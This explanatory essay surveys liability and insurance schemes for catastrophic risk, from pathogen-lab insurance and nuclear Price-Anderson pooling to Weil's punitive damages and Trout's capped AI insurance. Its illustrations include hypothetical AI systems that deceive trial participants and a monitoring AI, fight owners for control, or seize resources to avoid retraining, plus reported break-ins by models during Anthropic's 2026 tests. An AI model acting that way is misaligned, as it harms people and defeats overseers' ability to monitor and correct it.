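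Either rule would protect reporting but make the price less accurate. A laboratory that had three leaks in a year would pay the same as a more careful one, although its record is some of the best evidence available about its risk. This is probably worth accepting, because serious accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single laboratory, and everyone can learn from minor ones that are reported. The price would then have to depend mainly on what inspectors can see, such as equipment, procedures and the choice of experiment.

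A separate risk assessment for every proposal would also create a lot of paperwork. The authors would begin with only the research that the American funding pause covered, and they suggest setting one price for each broad category of work. Intelligence agencies might contribute information that outsiders lack about some categories. A category price can steer funders away from dangerous kinds of experiment, but it gives laboratories little reward for doing the same experiment more safely, because a laboratory that installs better filters still pays the same as everyone else in its category.

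Insurance can also produce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. Insurers usually address this with a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the laboratory pays itself. The deductible has to be large enough to matter to the laboratory but small enough for it to afford. Moral hazard is a weaker objection here than in most insurance because a judgment-proof laboratory, even without insurance, would leave others to bear most of a catastrophic loss.

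Much laboratory safety regulation aims to protect workers, as the 2014 note points out. Farquhar and colleagues think it suits most research, where an accident would harm the staff or perhaps the local community, but not experiments that could start a pandemic. This is one answer to laboratories that might ask why they should pay when they already meet demanding safety standards.

### Proof of insurance before publication

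If one country charged for risk and others did not, dangerous research might move abroad. Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay because they want to work at leading laboratories. They also propose that the top research journals agree to require proof of suitable liability insurance before publishing certain kinds of paper. A laboratory abroad would then need insurance to publish such papers in those journals, even if its own government did not require it.

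Journals would ask for proof of insurance only after the experiment, but scientists would know about the rule when they planned the work. It could affect them strongly, since their careers depend on publication. The rule would not affect military or commercial research that nobody intends to publish. It would also achieve little where the law does not make laboratories liable, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Journals would also have to become stricter. In a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals cited by Farquhar and colleagues, none reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds.

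### What governments and insurers have done

No government appears to have adopted either version of the plan in full, but parts of the insurance version were already law in Europe before the Oxford researchers proposed it.

Switzerland comes closest to charging research projects for their risk. Since 2004, its *Federal Act of 7 October 1983 on the Protection of the Environment* has made laboratories liable for damage caused by contained work with pathogens if they must give notice of the work or get permission for it. Victims do not need to prove fault. If a victim cannot prove the cause with certainty, the court may decide on the balance of probability. The *Ordinance of 9 May 2012 on Handling Organisms in Contained Systems* also requires laboratories working in the two highest of four risk classes to have insurance or equivalent security of 20 million francs for injury and property damage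 and 2 million for environmental damage.

These amounts would have covered only a small part of the losses from Pirbright. The ordinance also exempts federal institutions, and cantonal ones if the canton covers their liabilities. These exemptions defeat the purpose of pricing, because a laboratory without a policy has no premium to show a grant panel. They are reasonable if the only concern is whether victims will be paid, since a canton is unlikely to go bankrupt. According to the federal environment office's *Commentary on the Containment Ordinance*, laboratories must report serious escapes to the canton so that the authorities can improve safety measures. A report does not change the amount of cover that the ordinance requires, although an insurer could presumably still raise the premium.

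Austria has a lower minimum of €4,069,700 per accident for work with genetically modified organisms at the highest safety level, according to JUSLINE's online text of the law, *§ 79j GTG Deckungsvorsorge*. The federal and state governments are exempt there too.

Germany's genetic engineering act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *GenTG*) imposes liability without fault up to €85 million. It also requires the government to issue an ordinance making insurance or other cover compulsory at safety levels 2 to 4, but the government has not done so. The justice ministry has been examining whether compulsory cover is needed, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register that was still current in June 2026 (Lobbyregister, *Deckungsvorsorgepflicht für gentechnische Anlagen*, 2025).

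When the ministry asked the German insurers' association, GDV, for its view, GDV replied in *Gentechnikgesetz (GenTG)* (2025) that it knew of no shortage of cover, but that few insurers offer it and ordinary business policies now often exclude genetic engineering. A laboratory that wants cover has to negotiate it after an individual risk assessment. GDV warned that compulsory insurance would make cover more expensive and possibly scarcer, and that some facilities might have to close as a result. It added that most of the roughly 2,000 facilities concerned, such as those at universities, would probably be exempt.

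Insurers have an interest in resisting a law that would dictate the terms of their policies, but the letter still supports both sides. Some companies assess individual laboratories and sell them cover, as the Oxford plan requires. However, they do so cautiously, and in a country that caps liability at €85 million, far below the billions considered in the 2014 note.

The best-known attempt to interest insurers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. In June 2018 it brought experts together in London, where companies complained that there were no international standards for assessing and reducing the risks of such experiments. Insurers need an agreed description of good practice before they can reward it, so NTI thought insurance requirements were unlikely until standards existed. NTI (2018) cited the Oxford proposal, and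 the organisation planned a working group of scientists, insurers and reinsurers for 2019. However, its workshop in April 2019 served two other groups, and NTI described insurance as additional work still to be explored. It does not appear to have announced a standard or a policy since.

The United States, where the dispute began, has taken a different course. In 2025 it still had no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Outsiders trying to price the risk would also have had little information. In *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, urged the health department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of this research. A federal policy of July 2026 forbids funding for some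 dangerous gain-of-function work and sends other proposals to a single independent review body. According to CITI Program, a provider of research training, scientists and their institutions must first complete a full risk-benefit assessment, which the Oxford researchers had hoped to make unnecessary.

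## The case for strict liability and punitive damages against AI developers

A charge paid in advance depends on an estimate of the risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil instead proposes making AI developers pay through lawsuits after harm occurs. Tort law lets people sue over injuries that do not arise from a broken contract.

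Under Weil's proposal, developers would be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. They would also have to carry insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Weil's most unusual idea is that courts would award punitive damages after a warning shot, a harm small enough for the developer to compensate that reveals the risk of a much larger one. Courts would base these damages on the larger harm the developer had risked, and award them in addition to compensation for the harm actually suffered.

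### Dynamite, tigers and AI models

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon and highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay if the rubble injures a neighbour, and the owner of a pet tiger has to pay if it mauls someone. Weil would put frontier AI development in the same class.

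Gabriel Weil thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a small car would have done as well as a heavy one. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he argued that a person injured by AI would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, although nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. Arguing that the developer should never have released the model would probably not be enough.

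Ramakrishnan disputes this account of negligence because courts sometimes find an activity too dangerous to carry on at all. He quotes Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, who said in 1951 that if cricket on a ground created a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". He also cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a jury is unlikely to accept the excuse that nobody could have predicted what a developer's model would do.

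He adds that strict liability may work worse than negligence for the largest harms. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage under the safer release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might convince a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, and so save the company.

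This is a good argument against strict liability on its own, but a weaker one against Weil's full proposal, because punitive damages would distinguish between the two releases. The expected harm is $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second, and after a warning shot the developer would pay accordingly.

### Paying for a catastrophe that has not happened

Weil's main concern is uninsurable risk, a risk of harm so large that neither the liable party nor any insurer could pay for it. Nobody could sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that left no working courts. Even after a much smaller disaster, the developer would be unable to pay the damages. In almost every American state, relatives can sue over what they lost through a death, but nobody can recover damages for what life was worth to the person who died. Weil told Filan that, taken literally, this rule would put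 the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero.

So the developer has to pay for the risk of catastrophe when its system causes a smaller harm. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It tricks and coerces people into taking part, hides this from the staff and deceives a second AI system meant to monitor it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. But a system that would do this might have done something far worse. The jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

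That sum has little to do with what the participants lost. It is meant to make developers take account of the risk to everyone else, and it would do so whoever received the money. Weil suggests paying part of it into a fund for AI safety.

The economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument earlier about ordinary accidents. If only one victim in ten sues, a company that pays only compensation covers a tenth of the harm it does. Multiplying each award by ten corrects this. Weil extends the argument to the potential victims of a catastrophe that has not happened, who cannot sue.

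### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for S, the punitive damages due to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the expected harm from uninsurable risk, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer decided to train or deploy the model.
- CP is the harm this plaintiff actually suffered.
- CT is the total compensable harm to expect from the developer's conduct.
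- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, which measures how far precautions against the injury would also reduce the larger risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the larger risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, so that N is $1 billion. It also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller incident in which 100 people each lose $500,000. The smaller incident would cause $50 million of harm in total, so CT is $5 million, and each victim's loss is a tenth of CT. If EP equals EA, each victim receives $100 million in punitive damages, for a total of $10 billion. The developer has a 1-in-10 chance of paying this, so its expected punitive damages are $1 billion,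 which equals the expected harm that it could not otherwise be made to pay for.

The award has to be ten times N because nine times out of ten the developer pays nothing. Weil leaves out this step in his clinical trial example, where he sets the total award equal to N, or $2 billion. That gives the right incentive only if an incident of that kind was certain to happen. If the trial had only a 1-in-10 chance of going wrong in this way, the award should have been $20 billion. Weil also suggests that courts could calculate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which has the same problem.

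The elasticity term assigns most of the punitive damages to the failures whose prevention would most reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the model has a 1-in-10 chance of deceiving patients and a 1-in-10 chance of miscalculating their doses, and either failure would do $50 million of harm. Making the model more honest would also make a catastrophe much less likely, so the elasticity for deception is 0.9. Checking its arithmetic better would hardly affect the larger risk, so the elasticity for wrong doses is 0.1. Patients would then share $9 billion if the model deceived them and $1 billion if it gave them the wrong dose. The developer's expected punitive damages would still be $1 billion.

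### When the company cannot pay

If the developer in the first example were worth only $4 billion, a $10 billion award would bankrupt it. Its expected payment would be $400 million, and the other $600 million of expected harm would remain uninternalised. Punitive damages would still greatly increase the developer's expected loss. With compensation alone, it would face a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $4 billion in a catastrophe, an expected loss of $40,000.

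A company can pay the full award only if the chance of a warning shot is at least the expected harm divided by the company's assets. For a developer worth $500 billion, that minimum is 1 in 500 if the expected harm is $1 billion, and 1 in 5 if it is $100 billion.

Compulsory insurance would help small developers pay damages. A regulator would set the required cover according to the worst harm a model could do. The developer would have to find an insurer willing to sell that much cover at a price it could afford, or raise enough capital to insure itself. The insurer would also be a check on executives who overestimated their model's safety.

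Weil told Filan that liability policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, although his paper treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable. He would start by setting the limit of what counts as insurable near $10 billion. If a developer could show that it had $100 billion of cover, ordinary compensatory damages would apply to harms below that amount, and only larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

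### Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed penalties for near misses in *Foom Liability*. It concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control, and its values change so much that it kills everyone. Because many particular things have to happen together, Hanson expects many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails, for every complete case. If the penalties for near misses were large enough, companies would work to prevent them, which would also make the worst case less likely.

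Like Weil, he would use strict liability and compulsory insurance, but his damages follow a fixed rule:

D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

D is the total the developer owes and H is the harm to the victims. Policymakers choose M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above one. The exponent n counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
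- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others
- its owners were negligent in monitoring it

If M is $1 million and F is 3, an incident that does $10 million of harm costs the developer $99 million if it meets two of the eight conditions and about $72 billion if it meets all eight.

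Hanson wanted a policy that did not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. If the danger is small, few incidents will meet many of the conditions and the rule will cost little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said that if the rule were enforced worldwide, "I could see it actually helping". A contributor to the forum LessWrong, whose post is also called *Foom Liability*, at first thought the rule would amount to a near-total ban on the most advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a pause or ban. The contributor suggested requiring the most ambitious companies to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages.

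Weil would have courts estimate the harm a developer risked instead of counting conditions, as Hanson's rule does. He told Filan that many of the conditions are matters of degree, since a system may be only partly self-improving, and that he saw no good reason to give them equal weight. The rule would also work badly for misuse. A model that helped terrorists make a pathogen might kill millions yet meet only two or three conditions, because the terrorists, rather than the model, would have the bad intentions.

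But his rule is much easier to apply. Filan suggested a compromise, a simple rule designed to give roughly the same results as Weil's formula. Weil would be happy for legislators to enact such a rule if it were good enough, but he did not think anyone yet knew how to design one.

### If no warning shot comes

Neither scheme makes developers pay for a catastrophic risk that never causes a smaller accident. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers would have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe where such warning shots are unlikely.

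Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do terrible things and get away with them. Weil replied that a dangerous system could still fail in ways that people notice. It might care only about finishing a clinical trial it was running and not mind getting caught afterwards. It might also try to seize resources before it was strong enough to succeed, because waiting would risk retraining that changed its goals. A few such incidents would be enough for liability to deter developers. In principle none has to occur, as long as developers think one is likely to come before any catastrophe and take care to avoid it.

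A developer might use that care to eliminate small incidents while leaving the large risk unchanged, which Weil told Filan he worries about. If courts applied the formula exactly, this would not usually save the developer money. Suppose the developer in the worked example reduces the chance of the small incident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, with no effect on the chance of a catastrophe. The award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, so the expected bill is still $1 billion. But a company worth $20 billion could not pay the larger award, so its expected bill would fall to $200 million. The elasticity term partly guards against this, because it attaches the largest awards to incidents that are hard to prevent without also reducing the larger risk.

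The break-ins during Anthropic's tests in 2026 offer Weil some support, since they show that AI models can do small, traceable harm before anything worse happens. However, Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own records. Under Weil's scheme, that search could have exposed it to awards far larger than the damage its models did, which would give a developer that cared only about money good reason not to search.

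Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to have this effect in general. Replacing negligence with strict liability might make it worse, because evidence that a model caused harm would cost the company more. Punitive damages on Weil's scale would strengthen the incentive further.

### Asking a jury for a probability

A jury would have to estimate the expected harm from a disaster that did not happen. Weil suggests that specialists test the model for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the model could have followed it, and the chance that it would have if it could. Multiplying these two chances by the size of the harm gives the expected harm from that route. The sum over all the routes is a lower bound on the total expected harm, since the testers may have missed some.

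The jury would also have to avoid hindsight. A warning shot is evidence that the model was badly flawed, but it makes a catastrophe from that model less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil wants the estimate to reflect only what the developer knew or should have known when it made its decision.

Weil points out that regulators face a similar problem. To decide how strict to be, they need some estimate of the risk before a failure has provided any evidence about the model. He also thinks inaccurate juries won't do much damage if they award too much as often as too little, because developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount.

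This is true only if the company can afford the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. The average award is correct, but a company worth $10 billion can pay no more than that, so it can expect to pay only $5.5 billion.

The independent researcher Cristian Trout is more doubtful about the whole approach in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable, and thinks it may be hard to identify which small harms are related to uninsurable risks. A developer facing such unpredictable awards might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. Trout would instead make developers pay the government in advance for covering the uninsurable risk, at a price based on a regular survey of experts. Developers would then know which risks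 to reduce to lower their fees. Weil told Filan that he doubts anyone can assess a model's risk well enough before it has done any harm. He also objects that a simple tax on large models would charge careful and careless developers alike.

### What American law would have to change

Weil regards strict liability as a fairly modest request because courts would only be adding an activity to an existing category, though he expects they would need persuading. The punitive damages he wants would be a much larger change. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. Constitutional due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and in both the clinical trial and the worked example, the award is 200 times the harm to the victims. Trout calls this use of punitive damages unprecedented and warns that it would mean a major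 shift across all of tort law.

Weil argues that requiring recklessness for punitive damages does not serve deterrence, since compensation can be too low to deter a company whether or not it behaved badly. But many lawyers also see punitive damages as a way for society to condemn bad conduct, and on that view it is unfair to punish a developer that took every reasonable precaution.

Courts did not adopt Polinsky and Shavell's argument, and Weil told Filan that they would probably not adopt his either. He was more hopeful about legislation. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement, and might address much of the constitutional objection because developers would know the rule in advance. He admitted that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and said that many of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid to oppose the technology industry. He thought the chances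 of legislation might improve if politicians began to seriously consider banning advanced AI, because liability would then seem the milder option.

### Whether lawsuits should lead or fill gaps

Weil would put liability at the centre of AI policy and use other measures to cover what it misses. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would make liability subsidiary to regulation. They think lawsuits can fill the gap until regulators have real powers and can support regulation afterwards. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. But van der Merwe et al. would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

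Some critics doubt that lawsuits can deter harms larger than a company can pay for. They point out that claims can take years or decades, and that most settle before a court gives a ruling that could guide other developers. Because deterrence depends on what a company expects to pay, it works worst on companies that wrongly believe their models are safe, which may be the ones most eager to release them.

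Weil answers each of these points. Punitive damages would cover the largest harms, a statute could settle the rules before any case reached court, and insurers would restrain overconfident companies. But his scheme then needs legislators to act first and a regulator to decide how much insurance each model requires. He accepts that the insurance requirement makes the scheme "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and advance regulation.

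The remaining dispute is mostly over who is best placed to choose the precautions. Weil argues that a regulator must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it, whereas a developer that expects to pay damages has reason to find out for itself. Nobody knows how to make AI of unlimited capability safe, so he thinks no set of rules short of a ban on the most capable models could guarantee safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues emphasise precautions that companies already know how to take, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards against misuse. A regulator can require these of every company, including those that see no danger. Weil replies that companies facing liability would probably take them anyway. This is plausible for a developer that expects a warning shot, but much less so for one that does not.

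Weil accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with some harms, such as election interference. He also thinks direct regulation may be necessary for models that anyone can download, and to protect the most advanced models from hackers working for foreign states.

By 2026 Ramakrishnan was arguing that advance regulation was urgent, largely because liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. He wants the government or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models properly. Such investigations would also help Weil's scheme by uncovering warning shots that victims had missed and developers would rather not find.

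## The case for capped liability with pooled insurance and state backing

Punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes lose their deterrent effect once an award exceeds what a company and its insurer can pay. Other writers would therefore make the company liable up to a fixed sum, ensure that the money is available, and leave the state to deal with anything larger. Their usual model is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed compensation for American nuclear accidents since 1957.

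### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but utilities and equipment makers said they would probably stay out unless the law limited their liability. Insurers could not offer enough cover to reassure them, because one accident might cost more than an insurer owned, nobody could predict how often accidents would happen, and a few reactors would bring in little premium income. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) list these obstacles in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

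Insurers responded by forming pools, in which many companies each took a small share of every policy. In 1957 the pools could offer $60 million of cover. Congress promised that the government would pay the next $500 million, and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

The Act also channels liability to the reactor's operator. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims can claim from the operator without suing the valve's maker, and the operator's insurance covers the maker too. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences. Victims then need to prove only their injury or damage, the money they lost, and the link to the radiation.

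In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with one from the industry. Each operator had to pay up to $5 million per large reactor if an accident anywhere in the country cost more than the private insurance. By 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so these promises came to $400 million. Private cover had grown to $160 million, and the government's share fell to nothing. Congress later raised the payment per reactor steeply. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums:

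| Part of the loss | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, after the accident | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | A further 5% of the second layer |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million, and the owners pay the other $2.5 billion in equal shares of about $26 million per reactor. If the damage is $50 billion, the industry pays $16.3 billion. The Act commits Congress to consider compensation for the remaining $33.7 billion but does not say where the money would come from.

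Congress has to renew the Act from time to time so that it can cover new reactors. In 2021 the NRC recommended an extension of ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were preparing to deploy new reactor designs, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065.

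### Three Mile Island and the untested layers

The Act's largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters advanced evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. They settled a class action over residents' economic losses, a kind of loss for which most of Pirbright's neighbours recovered nothing. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses.

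The first layer therefore worked well. The rest of the scheme remains untested, because no American accident has cost the public more than the private insurance covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), a paper on insurance for AI, credited the Act with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and noted that the government has earned modest net revenue from the scheme. That revenue is poor evidence that the government charged the right price for its backing, because the catastrophe has not happened.

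The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan was much larger. Three reactors released radiation, and damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at an American site with three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. The NRC's figures allow a rough estimate of the subsidy's size. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. In the studies they collected, the worst accidents would cost between $6 billion and $57 billion outside the plant. If every damaged core led to a $57 billion accident, about $40 billion of that cost would be above the cap. The expected cost above the cap would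 then be around $200 million a year, or about $2 million per reactor.

That is about twice the average premium for a site with one reactor, which was $1.1 million in 2025. It is probably much too high for accidents of this size, since the core damage at Three Mile Island cost the public very little. But if the worst accident cost $200 billion, as one estimate of Fukushima's total damage suggests, the same calculation would give nearly $10 million per reactor.

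The cap also changes what a careless operator stands to lose. If a utility worth $5 billion with one reactor caused a $50 billion accident, it would lose everything under ordinary strict liability, and its victims would share $5 billion plus any insurance payout. Under the Act, the victims would share $16.3 billion, but the utility would owe only about $166 million, the same as the owner of any other reactor. The Act therefore does more to compensate victims of a large accident than to encourage operators to prevent one.

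Even with capped liability, a utility has a strong incentive to prevent an accident because it would lose its plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid in claims and expenses. A company that releases a dangerous AI model may suffer no comparable damage to its own property.

The second layer is also weak because nobody sets the money aside in advance. Operators would pay in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that companies could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor a year, but they used accounts from an ordinary year. After a disaster, the government might shut similar reactors, and their owners would then lose income just as the bills arrived. The total also shrinks whenever a reactor leaves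 the scheme.

### Trout's version for AI

Cristian Trout, who criticised Weil's use of punitive damages, proposes a law with a similar structure for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). It would set special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify these events by the size of the damage, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

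The developer would be strictly liable for harm from such an event, up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. Trout thinks the developer is usually best placed to prevent the harm. Customers know less than the developer about how a model works, and they have less control over AI systems as those systems act more independently. Making one party liable also limits what insurers might owe. Otherwise a single disaster could lead to claims against the developer, the company that hosted the model and thousands of customers, many of them insured by the same few firms.

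Kierans and colleagues also point out that, under nuclear law, operators who fail to take adequate security measures remain liable for harm caused by third parties. They think AI companies should likewise remain responsible when other people misuse their systems.

Trout's scheme, like Weil's, would make insurance compulsory because developers are judgment-proof and may be overconfident. Trout thinks the winner's curse affects developers as well as insurers, since the companies that grow fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger.

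A Price-Anderson law for AI would be hard to reconcile with Weil's proposal. The Act prohibits punitive damages in at least some nuclear cases, though American courts disagree about how widely the ban applies. A cap on total liability would also rule out the very large awards that Weil wants after a warning shot.

### Why a cap might increase the incentive to take care

Trout argues that a cap need not reduce what a company has to fear, because bankruptcy already limits even "unlimited" liability to the value of the company. A law can improve on this by setting the cap well above that value and requiring insurance to cover the difference.

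In the notation of Shavell's model, a company with assets A expects to lose p × min(L, A), where p is the chance of a disaster and L is the harm. If the law sets a cap C above A and the company insures for the whole of C, a fair premium is

p × min(L, C)

and the company pays it every year. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. Unlimited liability costs it an expected $50 million a year, while a $200 billion cap with full insurance costs $200 million. A precaution that halves the risk for $60 million would save the uninsured company only $25 million. It would cut the insured company's premium by $100 million, so only the insured company would buy it.

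This is the best argument for a cap, but it holds only if the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium, the cap exceeds the company's worth, and someone will sell that much insurance.

The second condition is a problem for the richest developers. The developer in an earlier example was worth $500 billion, so a $200 billion cap would remove more than half of what it stood to lose. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not lead to more care, because spending on safety probably stops rising beyond a certain level of liability. A higher cap would then only make companies do less of the risky work.

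But society may need less of this activity. Trout himself says in a later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), that competition has plausibly pushed AI companies' activity too high.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In the 2025 article, Trout proposes compulsory cover of about $2 billion or more, but expects ordinary insurers to stop offering it much above $500 million. A $2 billion policy adds little to what a company worth $50 billion could pay towards a trillion-dollar disaster. The main purpose of insurance that size is to give someone outside the company a reason to inspect it. The money between the policy limit and a $200 billion cap would have to come from the developer, its competitors or the state.

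Caps also make a new industry easier to finance, because the maximum liability is known. Trout argues that the benefits of AI to people outside the industry justify keeping premiums affordable. Weil has replied to such arguments that a government can reward useful work directly. A cap most helps the companies with the most dangerous models, whether or not those models are the most useful.

### A fee for the risk above the cap

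Since 1982 the owners of large American reactors have paid no one for the risk above the cap. Trout would have AI developers pay the government for it in advance. If the harm L is larger than the cap C, the company's total cost each year would be

p × C + p × (L − C) = p × L

The first term is the insurance premium and the second is the government's fee. In the example above, the developer would pay a premium of $200 million and a fee of $800 million. Together these equal the full expected harm of $1 billion, and liability would still be capped.

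Trout thinks the fees that nuclear operators used to pay are a poor model. The government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. A public agency would put a value on various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate their probability.

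Developers would have a reason to give low estimates. Trout would exclude each company's answers when calculating its fee, and have independent experts far outnumber company staff. He would also pay for honesty using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 20% of the group to choose "1 in 1,000" and 30% do, everyone who chose it earns a bonus. In theory, experts who expect most of the others to be honest do best by being honest too.

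The method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong. Trout's sample question is how likely a given disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If experts answered only that question, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models of the same size, which is the fault he finds in the nuclear fees. The experts would have to assess each company's precautions separately, and they would need information that developers now keep to themselves.

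The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula addresses the problem that safety research by one company also benefits its rivals, so each would prefer the others to pay for it.

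Developers would pay the fee in advance, so it could apply even to the risk of human extinction. Trout accepts that after extinction no one, including a government, could be made to pay damages.

State backing without a fee of this kind is much harder to defend. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that it could leave the profits from AI in private hands while the public pays for the losses, and could encourage countries to compete by weakening their rules. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* replies that a government that promises support in advance can ask for something in return, such as better security, more openness or payments towards the cost. The government would probably help victims of a large disaster even if it had promised nothing, and a formal scheme at least lets it set conditions while developers still want its backing.

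Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, also proposes three tiers but divides the losses differently. The industry's pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and a federal scheme would reinsure the largest losses. Another precedent is the American terrorism insurance programme. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, it supports private insurers only up to a point, so that they keep enough of the risk to have reason to price it properly.

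### An insurer owned by the developers

In September 2026 Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. They argue that someone needs to take charge of managing the risk. Like other critics of lawsuits, they object that courts are slow and most cases settle, and they add that a settlement drafted by lawyers replaces an expert investigation. The mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool its members' safety research.

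The pool would have a reason to do these things because its members' own money would be at stake. Suppose five developers form a mutual with equal shares, and one of them causes $2 billion of insured damage. Each loses $400 million, so the other four have a strong interest in how the fifth runs its tests. If claims are low, the surplus goes back to the members.

If the law required developers to have cover and only the mutual offered it, the mutual could enforce standards more easily than a commercial insurer, whose customers can leave for a less demanding competitor. Peer review could also spread lessons that a company might otherwise keep to itself. After the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, for instance, engineers from other developers could have examined the records and looked for the same mistake in their own test environments. The mutual could then have required developers to check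 internet connections as a condition of cover.

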